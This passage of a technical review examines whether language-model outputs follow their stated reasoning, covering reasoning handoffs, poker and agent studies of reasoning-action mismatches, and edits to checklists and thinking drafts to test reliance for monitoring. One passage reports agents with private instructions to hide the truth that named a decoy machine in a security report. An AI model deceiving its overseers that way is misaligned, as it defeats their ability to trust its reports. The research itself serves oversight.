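Much of the reasoning was thus unnecessary for success. The model may have relied on the earlier reasoning, but it could also have chosen the next action from the previous actions and their results, which were still in its input. For example, after an agent has opened the right product page and chosen a size, buying the product is an obvious next step even without a plan. Deleting the earlier reasoning as well would show how much of the recovery came from the record of actions alone.

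The outputs are also short commands that either match the original or don't, so recovery rates for actions are probably a poor guide to how well a model's written reasons hold up over a long exchange.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let developers pass back

In commercial systems, developers don't have full control over this handoff. OpenAI and Anthropic don't show developers their models' raw reasoning, but they let developers send it back in a form that only the company's systems can read.

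The rules depend on whether the model is in the middle of a turn. When a model calls a tool, such as a weather lookup, it must wait for the result before finishing its answer. OpenAI tells developers to return the reasoning together with the tool's result, and Anthropic's *Thinking* requires this. If the model looked up the weather because the user is planning a picnic, it can then continue from that reasoning.

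Some newer models keep reasoning from earlier turns after the user sends a new message. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), OpenAI's system discarded this reasoning, and its models were trained to work best without it in ordinary conversation. By default, the system still discards it for models released before GPT-5.6, but the GPT-5.6 models reuse it. Anthropic also keeps earlier reasoning for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors, while many older Claude models keep only the reasoning from the current turn.

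Newer models also come with stricter conditions for reusing their reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that each block of reasoning is tied to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message. If the developer changes any of these, the request may fail, or the system may drop the reasoning and let Claude answer without it. Switching to another model can also make the reasoning unreadable. OpenAI removes reasoning when a developer switches model families or, from GPT-6.2 onwards, edits what came before it. OpenAI describes the removals as a safeguard against distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's outputs. Anthropic enforced its rules first on new accounts, where it saw the most distillation-related abuse.

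These conditions are hard to meet in a system with separate prompts for deciding and writing. The Mafia agent in *Time to Talk*, for example, uses one set of instructions for its scheduler and another for its generator. If this design ran on one of Anthropic's newest models, changing the system prompt between calls would make the scheduler's reasoning unusable. A developer could instead keep a single conversation and add the writing instruction at the end, or have the decision step state its reasons as ordinary text.

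The reasoning that Claude displays is a summary of the original by a different model, so a writing step that receives only the summary may miss a detail that affected the decision. Outside researchers can withhold Claude's hidden original reasoning from a later turn, but they can't edit it, for example by changing Thursday to Wednesday, to test the effect.

### Published scores for keeping the reasoning

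In OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, GPT-5's score on Tau-Bench Retail, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when the model could refer to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI also switched from its older programming interface to its newer one, so the 4.3-point gain may not come entirely from the reasoning. In an earlier comparison that changed neither the prompt nor the setup, OpenAI found that returning the reasoning improved results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by about 3%.

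Anthropic says that keeping earlier thinking does not hurt performance, but gives no figures. This may be true of Claude despite the trouble in MadAgents, which used another company's model and put the reasoning into a conversation that several agents shared.

Both of OpenAI's scores measure task success, so an agent could score well by issuing the correct refund even if it gave the customer the wrong reason. A higher success rate is therefore a good argument for keeping the reasoning, but weak evidence that the final text agrees with that reasoning.

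### Testing the text against the reasons

None of these comparisons keeps the decision fixed, varies the reasons given for it and then scores free text for consistency with those reasons. A test like this on the group-chat assistant would always give the writing step the same chat and the label "speak", and would vary only whether it also gets the deadline reason, the acronym reason or no reason. The writing step would write many messages under each condition.

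Suppose 60% of the messages correct the deadline when the writer receives no reason. If this rises to 95% with the deadline reason and falls to 10% with the acronym reason, the writer is relying on the reason it receives. If it stays near 60% with either reason, the writer is relying on the chat instead. A fourth condition with the full reasoning would show whether the extra text makes the messages more consistent or only longer.

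### Choosing how much to pass on

Passing the full reasoning preserves more of the decision, but includes material that the decision step considered and rejected. For example, an assistant might reason that the group has the deadline wrong, that an acronym needs explaining but can wait, and that the contract says Wednesday, before correcting this to Thursday. The text-generation step could then explain the acronym anyway or use the wrong day. The short reason "The contract says Thursday, and they have agreed on Friday" avoids both risks, but omits anything else that mattered, such as a decision to word the correction gently because a new colleague made the mistake.

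Full reasoning can also carry private information forward. Anthropic advises developers who delete a secret from a conversation to also delete all the reasoning after the secret first appears, because that reasoning could still give the model access to it.

The number of reread tokens grows quickly in a long conversation because the model rereads the retained text at every turn. If each turn adds r tokens of reasoning, the model has reread r × n(n − 1)/2 tokens after n turns. Over 20 turns, that is 95,000 tokens if each turn adds 500 tokens of reasoning, and 7,600 if each adds a 40-token note. Caching lowers the price of rereading, but the text still takes up space in the model's input.

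The shopping results support passing a short statement of the evidence by default, and CAPA's single committed proposition is similarly brief. The shopping results also suggest that the right length depends on the case. A label without reasons may be enough when the chat contains one obvious error.

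## Agent records: reasoning, stated decisions and actions compared

An agent's log often contains its reasoning, the decision it declared and the action it then took. A researcher can identify what the reasoning concluded in finished runs and count how often the conclusion, the declared decision and the action disagree, without changing the runs. Identifying the conclusion is the hardest part, because the reasoning is ordinary prose and may discuss several options before settling on one. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) found that the count can depend heavily on how the conclusion is identified.

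### Poker with a reference answer

Wang had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against one another in a simulator. Poker suits this method because a program can use two numbers to calculate a reasonable action to compare with the model's. *Equity* is the player's estimated chance of winning, which Wang's program found by simulating the rest of the hand 500 times. *Pot odds* are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after paying it. For example, paying 10 chips to compete for a pot of 50 gives pot odds of 10/60, or about 0.167. The reference rule is roughly to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

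Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands under four prompts. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a line beginning "DECISION:", then the action in a format the simulator could execute. Wang first asked how often the declared decision differs from the action, and how much that rate depends on how the decision is elicited and extracted. The second question was whether the decision follows from the model's stated numbers and rule, and whether putting the rule in the prompt makes models follow it more often.

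### Options mentioned in passing

Wang extracted decisions in two ways. The first used a parser that searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and generally kept the last match. The second used only the DECISION line.

| Model | Mismatch with action, phrase parser | Responses the parser could use | Mismatch with action, DECISION line | Responses with a usable line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
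| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Suppose a model writes "I should raise here. With a weaker hand it would be best to call", and then raises. The parser uses the last matching phrase, "best to call", so it records a decision to call followed by a raise. The DECISION line would contain "raise", which matches the action. DeepSeek-Reasoner has no parser result because it returns its reasoning separately from its answer, leaving the parser only three usable responses.

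Wang attributes most of the parser's mismatches to errors of this kind. Gemini's two figures are better evidence for this than Haiku's because they could both come from the same 441 decisions. Haiku's two figures probably come from different runs with different prompts, since Wang's confidence intervals imply that the 26.4% was calculated from about 195 decisions and the 0.7% from about 1,900.

With the DECISION line, the researcher also compares the action with that line instead of with the model's prose. If a model argues for raising, writes "DECISION: call" and then calls, its action contradicts its prose but matches the line. Some of the parser's mismatches may therefore have been real, and Wang reports no hand check of the flagged cases that would show how many. The low mismatch rates are also less impressive than they look, because the model writes the decision and the action almost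 next to each other in one response, so agreement requires little more than copying a word. Turning "object to Friday" into a tactful message in a separate writing call is harder.

### Decisions that don't follow from the reasons

For the second question, Wang's prompt required the model to write four labelled lines before the action: its estimate of its equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. Software could then apply the rule to the model's numbers and compare the result with the decision.

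Haiku produced 1,928 complete responses over 150 hands, and 62.1% of its decisions matched the reference action. Of the wrong decisions that Wang could classify, 37.8% had an equity estimate off by more than 0.15, and 28.8% were near a threshold. In the remaining 33.4%, or 218 decisions, the numbers were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. These 218 make up 11.3% of all complete responses, compared with a mismatch of 0.7% between declared decisions and actions.

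In one case, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. The rule was to raise when equity was above 0.217, but Haiku decided to call, explaining that its hand was only marginally strong against several opponents. All but one of the 218 errors were similarly cautious. Wang argues that hedging must be overriding the rule, because a model that was merely bad at comparing numbers would err in both directions.

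The rule itself may account for part of this pattern. It calls for a raise very often, and when it does, any error is on the cautious side because every alternative is more cautious. If a player can stay in for free, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. Many good players would check instead, which means staying in without betting. Some of Haiku's departures from the rule may therefore have been sensible plays.

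Haiku didn't choose the rule either, since the prompt dictated its exact wording. In the example, the response contains a formula that supports raising and a sentence about a marginal hand that supports calling. Haiku decided to call, which fits the sentence. A developer who passed only the four labelled lines to the writing step would be passing on a decision to call and a rule that contradicts it.

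Haiku followed the rule more often when Wang prompted it to apply the rule mechanically and without caveats about the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Without this instruction, DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its complete responses, and most of its classified errors came from poor equity estimates. The misapplication rate therefore varies considerably between models, although DeepSeek's figure excludes the 38% of responses that lacked a usable decision.

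The check is only partly independent of the reference policy, though Wang describes it as independent. Wang looked for misapplied rules only among decisions that differed from the reference action. The count therefore leaves out cases where a model misapplied its rule but still chose the reference action, so 11.3% may be too low.

Adding the rule to a prompt that allowed no visible reasoning had no consistent effect. Agreement with the reference rose from 53.1% to 54.6% for Haiku and from 54.7% to 59.9% for DeepSeek, but fell from 55.9% to 49.3% for Gemini.

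### Other ways to extract a conclusion

Wang's study refines an earlier result from *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reported a "knowing-doing gap", in which models reason soundly and then act differently. For example, the small model Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a three and a ten, then raised. GPT-4.1-mini rated 20 reasoning traces per model for consistency with the action, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the models' average scores ranged from 1.53 to 1.88.

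A model judge can use the context of a phrase, which Wang's parser couldn't. However, one overall score doesn't distinguish a model that draws the wrong conclusion from one that draws the right conclusion and ignores it. Model judges also misread passing mentions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash looked for steps where an agent proposed an action and then abandoned it. A human review confirmed only 40 of 60 of its labels. In most of the errors, it mistook a choice of where to begin a search for a change of mind.

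In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate phone apps. They had a second model infer which tap or swipe the agent's reasoning implied, then checked both that action and the one the agent took against the correct action. In 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning pointed to the correct action more often than the agent took it. Even the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, reasoned correctly and then acted wrongly in more than 10% of steps.

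The second model, the evaluator, also saw the phone's screen, because reasoning such as "click the confirm button below" makes no sense without it. If the reasoning is vague, the evaluator may identify the correct button from the screen and attribute that choice to the reasoning, which would exaggerate the gap. Dong and colleagues found that the evaluator's labels agreed well with human labels, but they had first discarded the cases that annotators found undecidable or disagreed about. Those cases are probably the hardest for the evaluator too.

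A safer approach is to calculate the conclusion from numbers, as Wang did. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma2 27B a game in which it repeatedly chooses between buttons with unknown rewards. They asked it to calculate a score for each button, combining the button's past rewards with a bonus if it had rarely been tried, and then to act on the scores. In 87% of its calculations, the right button had the highest score. Even when the calculation was right, the model chose the button with the highest score only 21% of the time, and chose the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time. Schmied and colleagues read the action from a labelled field, so passing mentions can't explain this gap. However, the result comes from a fairly small model released in 2024.

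*CURA* (2026) uses software to flag cases where an agent says in its reasoning that it will change strategy but then repeats one of its last three actions. This check is easy to automate and doesn't require extracting a full conclusion, but a repeated action can be part of a new strategy, as when an agent decides to look further down a list and presses "next" again.

How closely agents' actions match their stated decisions also depends on how long they have to act. *CivBench* (2026) compares the commitments in agents' planning notes with their later actions in the strategy game Civilization VI. The agents scored 40.8% for carrying them out within 5 turns, 57.7% within 10 and 63.4% within 20, with half credit for partial execution. An early check would count many delayed actions as broken commitments. Even after 20 turns, an agent may have dropped a plan for a good reason, as Cicero's plans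 could change after it had sent a message.

### Mismatches in failure taxonomies

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in systems of several cooperating agents, one of which is a mismatch between reasoning and action. Its dataset contains more than 1,600 labelled runs, and these mismatches account for 13.2% of the failures. In one example, a code-searching agent finds the right fix but reports something else in its handoff to the planning agent.

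The 13.2% is a share of failures, so it can't be compared directly with Wang's percentages, which are shares of decisions. If a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 of them fail, 13.2% of the failures is two or three decisions, or about 0.3% of the total.

Human annotators and OpenAI's o1 model labelled whole runs without first recording what each piece of reasoning concluded. The human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figure for o1 was 0.77. These scores cover the whole taxonomy, so they don't establish how reliably the annotators or o1 recognised this mismatch.

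Whether an agent's action is labeled as consistent with its reasoning can depend on which sentence the reader treats as the conclusion. In 3 of 25 cases examined in *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent noticed a constraint and then reasoned that it should proceed anyway, so the action contradicts the first part of the reasoning but follows from the second.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of analysis to agents that represent different people or organisations. Their 20 failure types, drawn from more than 2,500 runs, distinguish an agent that notices a problem and doesn't act on it from one that never draws the obvious conclusion. A merchant told one shopping agent that an item would be restocked in 18 days. The agent noticed that the warehouse's records showed units in stock, but still gave up on the purchase.

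In another example, a report on a security incident correctly named the compromised computer in its prose but listed a decoy in the field that determined which machine to isolate. Some agents in the security scenarios had private instructions to hide the truth, so the mismatch may be deliberate. Shekkizhar and colleagues checked the most consequential labels against logs of what the agents did, but relied on automated labelling for much of the analysis. They make claims about which failures occur, but not about how often they occur.

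### Frequency and cause

If there is a reliable way to extract conclusions, records can show how often reasoning, decisions and actions disagree, and in which models or situations. A real mismatch also shows that the stated conclusion alone did not determine the action. Even when they match, the reasoning may not have caused the action, since Haiku's weak cards could have led to both the argument for folding and the fold.

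Editing an agent's reasoning can test whether that reasoning affects its actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), such edits strongly shifted which action an agent preferred in a simple grid world.

### A separate field for the decision

The simplest lesson for developers from the poker study is to put the decision in its own field. The group-chat assistant's reasoning may also mention options it rejected, such as explaining the acronym. A writing step that has to find the decision in that prose could make the same mistake as Wang's parser. A field containing "correct the deadline to Thursday" removes that ambiguity and gives the developer a clear decision to compare with the final message.

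The system also needs a plan for missing fields. Wang could exclude incomplete responses from the analysis, but a live assistant has to do something when the decision is missing. Asking the model again is safer than guessing the decision from the prose.

A decision field can still contradict the reasons beside it, as in Haiku's call with an equity of 0.42. If the reasons include numbers and a rule, ordinary software can recalculate the result and stop the handoff when it differs from the decision. Most reasons in a work chat can't be checked this way, so a person or another model would have to judge whether a reason such as "the contract says Thursday" supports the correction.

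## Experiments that edit a checklist or trace before the final output

Wang's poker program recalculated decisions from the numbers the models had written down, but never changed those numbers to see whether the decisions would change. Somov and colleagues ran such tests on models that fill in a structured record, such as a grading checklist, before giving a final output.

In one case, Qwen-3 8B grades a student's explanation of why each successive electron takes more energy to remove from a silicon atom. The checklist has eight items, and the grade is the number of items marked True. The model marks seven items True and gives a 7. The researchers then change one of those seven to False and ask for the grade again, without changing the question or the student's answer. The model now gives a 6, which matches the edited checklist.

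### A fixed rule for every edit

The full procedure has five steps:

1. The model reads the input X, fills in the record M and gives an output Y.
2. Software applies a fixed rule C to the record to find the output it implies, C(M).
3. The researchers replace M with an edited record, M\*. If the model's record was right, they introduce an error that changes the implied output. If it was wrong, they substitute the correct record.
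4. The model receives X again, along with M\*, and gives a new output, Y\*.
5. The researchers check whether Y\* equals C(M\*).

In step 4, the edited record appears at the start of the model's response, as if the model had written it. The response stops just before the grade, so the model can fill in the grade but can't change the record or object to it.

When a fixed rule such as "add up the points" determines the output, each edit has exactly one correct result. Without such a rule, it is often unclear how an edit should affect the output. For example, if a researcher deletes the group-chat assistant's reason that a new colleague made the mistake, the message might become blunter, or it might reasonably stay the same.

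In an example with invented weights, a rubric gives 4 points for naming the right electron shell, 2 for mentioning the distance from the nucleus and 1 for citing the formula. A record of True, True, False implies a score of 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. If a researcher changes the second item to False, the record implies 4. If the model still answers 6, the edit has had no effect. If it answers 5, the edit has had some effect, but the model hasn't applied the rule correctly. The prompts in the actual study give every item equal weight.

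Counting changed answers is a weaker test. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026) tested models that answer questions from a text version of a diagram. The largest model gave the original correct answer in at most 3.5% of cases after one edit to a connection that mattered to the question, and in 92 to 94% after a similar edit to an irrelevant connection. Its answers clearly depended on the content of the text, but these scores don't measure how many of the new answers were right for the edited diagram.

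### Scores before and after the edit

Somov and colleagues calculate two scores:

F_ID = share of cases where Y = C(M)

F_Strong = share of cases where Y = C(M) and Y\* = C(M\*)

F_ID (in-distribution, meaning before any edit) measures how often the output agrees with the model's own record. F_Strong also requires the new output to fit the edited record, so it cannot exceed F_ID. The gap between them is the share of cases in which the original output fitted the model's own record but the new output did not fit the edited one.

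Four invented cases, using the weights above, illustrate the scoring:

| What the model does | Own record implies | First grade | Edited record implies | Second grade | Counts toward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Follows the edit | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | F_ID and F_Strong |
| Ignores the edit | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | F_ID only |
| Adds up wrongly after the edit | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | F_ID only |
| Adds up wrongly before the edit | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Neither |

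F_ID is 75% and F_Strong is 25%, a gap of 50 points. The gap widens by the same amount whether the model ignores the edit or adds up wrongly after it, but only ignoring the edit suggests that the model bypassed its record.

Arithmetic mistakes alone can produce a sizeable gap. Suppose a model always relies on the record but makes an addition error one time in five. If its mistakes are independent, F_ID is 80% and F_Strong is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, a gap of 16 points. The average gap on the grading task was only slightly larger, and the paper's later experiments with software tools suggest that difficulty in applying the rule explains much of that gap.

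### Results for four kinds of record

The study covers 12 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The researchers turned off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning so that all the models would work the same way.

| Dataset | Cases | Record | Output | Average gap (points) |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| RiceChem | 1,233 | Checklist for a student's chemistry answer | Grade | 18 |
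| AVeriTeC | 178 | Yes/no answers to questions about a claim | Supported or refuted | 24 |
| CRUXEval | 788 | Values of the variables at each line of a short Python program | The program's result | 24 |
| TabFact | 1,252 | Formal query about a table | True or false | 7 |

These averages include all 12 models. Somov and colleagues report 18 to 23 points for the first three datasets, but that range matches their results for individual models only if the largest model, Qwen3-235B, is left out.

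TabFact's small gap is not a sign of greater reliance, because several of the smaller models rarely gave an output that fitted their own query, so their agreement could not fall far. Gemma-2 2B did so in only 4% of cases, which limits its gap to 4 points. Formatting may also have lowered some scores. Llama-3.2 3B got 0% of these true/false questions right. Poor reasoning alone is unlikely to produce that score, so the scoring software probably couldn't read its answers.

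The AVeriTeC figure is also uncertain. The instructions require the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't give a rule for combining yes and no answers, so the model has to infer one from worked examples in the prompt. For the eight models tested in both an earlier version of the paper and the current one, the average gap on this dataset fell from 48 points to 20. The result evidently depends heavily on details of the prompts or scoring.

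### Why a model may follow a checklist but not a program trace

The gap between Qwen3-235B's F_ID and F_Strong was 59 points on CRUXEval (0.74 and 0.15) but 13 points on RiceChem. The next two largest models, Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen-3 32B, had gaps of 6 and 10 points on RiceChem. F_Strong divided by F_ID gives the share of initially consistent cases that stayed consistent after the edit. This share was about 20% for Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval and between 84% and 91% for all three models on RiceChem.

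The direct path probably explains most of this difference. One sample program adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y, and returns twice y. For an input of 3, the correct trace has y = 4 and the result is 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7, which implies a result of 14. But the prompt still contains the program and the input, so a model that can follow short programs can work out 8 again.

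On RiceChem, too, the prompt still contains the student's answer, but the grade depends on eight separate judgments about it, so a model that skips the checklist has no comparably easy way to reach the grade. Without a checklist, the 11 models tested this way gave the right grade only 27% of the time on average. On AVeriTeC, the same models gave the right verdict 82% of the time without a checklist and only 61% with one, so a model that relied fully on its checklist there would have made more mistakes than one that answered directly.

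A formatting problem could also have contributed to Qwen3-235B's low score on CRUXEval, but it is a less likely explanation than the direct path. The model got 71% of the CRUXEval results right before the edits, and it had little trouble completing a half-written response on RiceChem. The evidence for a formatting problem comes from AVeriTeC, where the model was right only 40% of the time. Guessing between two verdicts would be right about 50% of the time, so some of its answers there were probably unreadable.

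A better test of the direct path is to remove it and repeat the same edits. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) did this with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. Each puzzle lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim must be true, such as that A and C have a common effect. In the first turn, the model writes a graph of what causes what, marking any directions the data leave open. In the second turn, it uses the graph to answer yes or no. The claim counts as true only if it holds in every causal structure the graph allows, so this task also has a fixed rule.

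In one full run, the model's answers agreed with its own valid graphs 98.7% of the time. For 192 puzzles, Sun and colleagues then replaced the correct graph with another valid graph that reversed the right answer:

| What the second turn received | Answer changed to fit the new graph | Answer changed when only the order of the entries changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Graph and claim | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| Graph, claim and original puzzle | 28.1% | 3.1% |

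The model could read and use the new graphs, since it usually followed them when it was not shown the puzzle. Showing it the puzzle lowered that rate by 62 percentage points, a drop that the 98.7% agreement alone would not have revealed. The puzzle gave the model another way to reach the answer and evidence that the new graph was wrong.

The graph improved the model's answers even though the model didn't always follow it. Over three runs, writing a graph before answering raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false yes answers, from 77.5 to 86.5. When the model instead wrote its analysis as ordinary prose in the first turn, it scored 67.6, compared with 73.0 for answering in a single turn in the matching run.

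A developer could similarly hide the chat from the group-chat assistant's writing call to make it depend more on the stated reason. But without the chat, the call could fail to correct mistakes in the reason or match the tone of the conversation.

### Errors introduced and errors corrected

In Somov and colleagues' study, models tended to follow edits that made a correct record wrong more reliably than edits that corrected a wrong record. The difference was most consistent on RiceChem and smallest on AVeriTeC, while results on TabFact varied between models.

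If models ignore corrections more often than they ignore introduced errors, reviewing a handoff may not keep its mistakes out of the final text. A reviewer might change "the contract says Wednesday" to the correct "Thursday" before the writing call, and the message could still say Wednesday.

However, the researchers introduced errors only into records the model had filled in correctly, and made corrections only to records it had filled in incorrectly. The second group probably contains harder cases, in which the model is also more likely to apply the rule badly. In the paper's sample correction, Qwen-3 8B marked four checklist items True but gave a grade of 6. The paper describes that checklist as supporting a 6, but the paper's own rule implies a 4, so the grade didn't match the checklist even before the edit. After the researchers supplied the correct checklist, with two True items, the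 model gave the right grade of 2.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a rough idea of how much the choice of cases can matter. They tested recent models on arithmetic problems with several linked steps, then on the same problems with one intermediate value changed. They changed the problem itself, so the model had no earlier record to follow or ignore.

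GLM-5.3 solved 50.7% of 1,000 changed problems. It solved 58.1% of those whose original version it had solved, which implies about 43% of the rest. A researcher comparing the two groups could easily mistake this 15-point difference for an effect of whether the model accepts corrections to its record, but the two are unrelated. The other three models that sometimes failed the original problems, one from the GLM family and two from DeepSeek V4, showed differences in the same direction, though only one of the three differences was statistically significant on its own.

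Difficulty may therefore account for part of the asymmetry that Somov and colleagues found. Researchers could test how much by giving the model both a correct and an incorrect record for every case, regardless of how it had filled in its own.

### When ignoring an edit is sensible

Many of these edits make the checklist or trace false. In the silicon example, the edited item concerned whether the student had correctly explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy, which the student had done, as the reference checklist records. A grader who noticed the false entry and still gave a 7 would grade the student correctly but fail the test. A programmer who saw y = 7 beside code that produces 4 would probably trust the code. Qwen3-235B's low score on CRUXEval could partly result from the model correctly relying on the code over a false trace.

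A false edit can still be a valid way to measure reliance. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) separates an edit's validity from its truth, and allows edits that make a claim false as long as they change nothing else. A high score still isn't necessarily desirable, because a grading system that accepts any altered checklist would score perfectly and give students the wrong grades.

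Models tend to follow introduced errors more readily than corrections. This is some evidence that they don't ignore edits because they detect false entries, since they should then follow corrections more readily. The evidence is weaker because the corrections applied to cases that were already difficult for the models.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how models recover from errors in their stated reasoning. They planted wrong numbers in solutions to mathematical word problems and let GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue. They called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error before reaching the right answer, and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

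All three models recovered more often when the planted number was too large by 101 than by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often when the wrong number contradicted one stated earlier, and least often when the error appeared twice. So the models rejected a number more often when they had better evidence against it, which is reasonable. But only a faithful recovery leaves a record that a later reader can follow, because after a silent one the written reasoning supports a different answer from the one the model gives.

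Somov and colleagues' format makes faithful recovery impossible, because the model is allowed to write only the final output. A model that spotted the false checklist entry would look the same as one that never used the checklist. Suspicion of tampering is a less likely reason for ignoring the edits, because Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent reasoning models detect changes to their reasoning with only very modest accuracy. However, a model can prefer the input to a record that contradicts it without suspecting that anyone altered the record.

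When the reasons passed to a writing call conflict with the chat, the safest response is to report the conflict. If the handoff gives Wednesday and the chat gives Thursday, the writing call could return the discrepancy to the decision step instead of silently using one of the days.

### From checklists to written messages

The 12 models are now old, and turning off Qwen 3's reasoning makes the group less like current systems. The largest commercial models are missing because, as Somov and colleagues explain, researchers can't edit the reasoning in most of them. The graph experiment adds evidence from a newer model, but that model also has open weights.

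How closely a model follows an edit also depends on what the model still has to do after it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026), Qwen3-4B follows a chain of facts about made-up names and writes down the name it reaches at each step. The researchers replaced one of these names and let the model continue. In 88.2% of 873 edits, the model reached the answer that the new name implied, even though the original facts were still in the prompt.

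This is far above the 28.1% for the graphs with the puzzle visible, though the models and tasks differ. One likely reason is that the model could continue from the edited name one lookup at a time, but to ignore it would have had to work through the earlier links again. The prompt also contained all the facts needed to continue from the new name, so the model never reached a dead end that might have revealed the edit.

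Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its own steps, because changing the model's internal activations at the same step produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, less often than editing the text did. The rate for text edits is more relevant to a handoff between two separate calls, since the second call receives only text.

None of these experiments tests free prose. A grade either equals the total or doesn't, but a message could name the right day, give the wrong reason for it and offend the new colleague. Even a simple edit could have a partial effect. If an experimenter changes the stated reason from Thursday to Wednesday while the chat still shows Thursday, the model might mention both days and ask someone to check.

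Researchers can still predict how some parts of a message should change after an edit. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* proposes writing down the expected direction of change before asking for the new answer, and rejecting edits where that direction is ambiguous. The edited step must also not give away the expected answer. For the group-chat assistant, swapping the deadline reason for the acronym reason has a clear expected effect, but deleting the mention of the new colleague has one only if a researcher first decides what counts as a blunter message.

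## Experiments that change or swap free-form reasoning

Unlike a completed checklist, which implies one grade, free-form reasoning may discuss every possible answer before settling on one. Researchers who edit it therefore often change its conclusion and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, did this with models that write a *thinking draft*, a chain of thought in a separate stage before the visible answer. The two stages resemble a decision step and a generation step, except that the same model normally writes both in one continuous output.

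They edited the end of each draft in one of two ways. A *direct* edit added a bare statement that, after considering all this, some wrong option was the best answer. A *plausible* edit added a short argument for the wrong option, written by GPT-4o-mini in the style of the draft. The model then answered under two conditions. In *standard answering*, it could write an explanation first, and in *immediate answering*, it had to answer straight away.

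*Draft-answer consistency* is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the edited conclusion. *Draft reliance* is the share in which the model gives the same answer whether or not it writes an explanation.

High draft reliance doesn't show that the draft caused the answer, because a model that ignored the draft and gave its own preferred answer both times would score 100%. QwQ-32B comes fairly close to this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. It had the highest draft reliance and the lowest consistency of the six models there. The other test set was an 88-question subset of MMLU about global facts.

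| Model | Draft reliance, GPQA | Consistency, GPQA | Consistency, MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-7B | 48.65% | 39.67% | 78.34% |
| R1-8B | 68.19% | 43.51% | 57.33% |
| R1-14B | 71.21% | 46.37% | 64.59% |
| R1-32B | 67.08% | 40.82% | 81.75% |
| OR1 | 66.84% | 29.94% | 49.63% |
| QwQ | 83.83% | 19.54% | 13.39% |

DeepSeek trained the four distilled R1 models on the output of its larger model, R1. All the figures average over both kinds of edit, and the consistency figures also average over both answering conditions. The drafts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, so the models were continuing another model's reasoning.

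Random guessing among four options would match the edited conclusion 25% of the time. QwQ matched it less often than that on both test sets, which suggests that it often went back to the answer the rest of the draft supported. That may be right when one sentence contradicts pages of argument, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from the edited conclusion can improve accuracy. They measure consistency because people who monitor a model by reading its drafts need the answer to follow from what they read.

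### What the model adds while answering

On one MMLU question, QwQ gave two confident explanations from the same edited draft that contradict each other about the data. The question asks for a percentage of people from Tunisia as of 2018, and the options are 24%, 39%, 54% and 69%. The edited draft ended in favour of 39%. When QwQ had to answer immediately, it chose 39% and then explained that the other options, including 24%, didn't fit the reported data. When it could explain first, it cited a 2018 Pew survey, wrote that 39% or higher didn't fit the data for Tunisia, and chose 24%.

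On GPQA, immediate answering raised consistency in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and edit. The largest rise was for R1-7B after direct edits, from 23.12% to 76.78%. R1-7B could evidently read and repeat the edited conclusion, but it often reached a different answer when it had room to write an explanation, so the model was still reasoning in the answer stage.

The paper reports only one exception to this pattern, QwQ after direct edits on GPQA. However, in its MMLU results, immediate answering lowered consistency in 6 of 12 combinations, mostly by a few points. The distilled models wrote much less before answering MMLU questions (R1-32B averaged 21 tokens, compared with 315 on GPQA), so immediate answering had little extra reasoning to remove.

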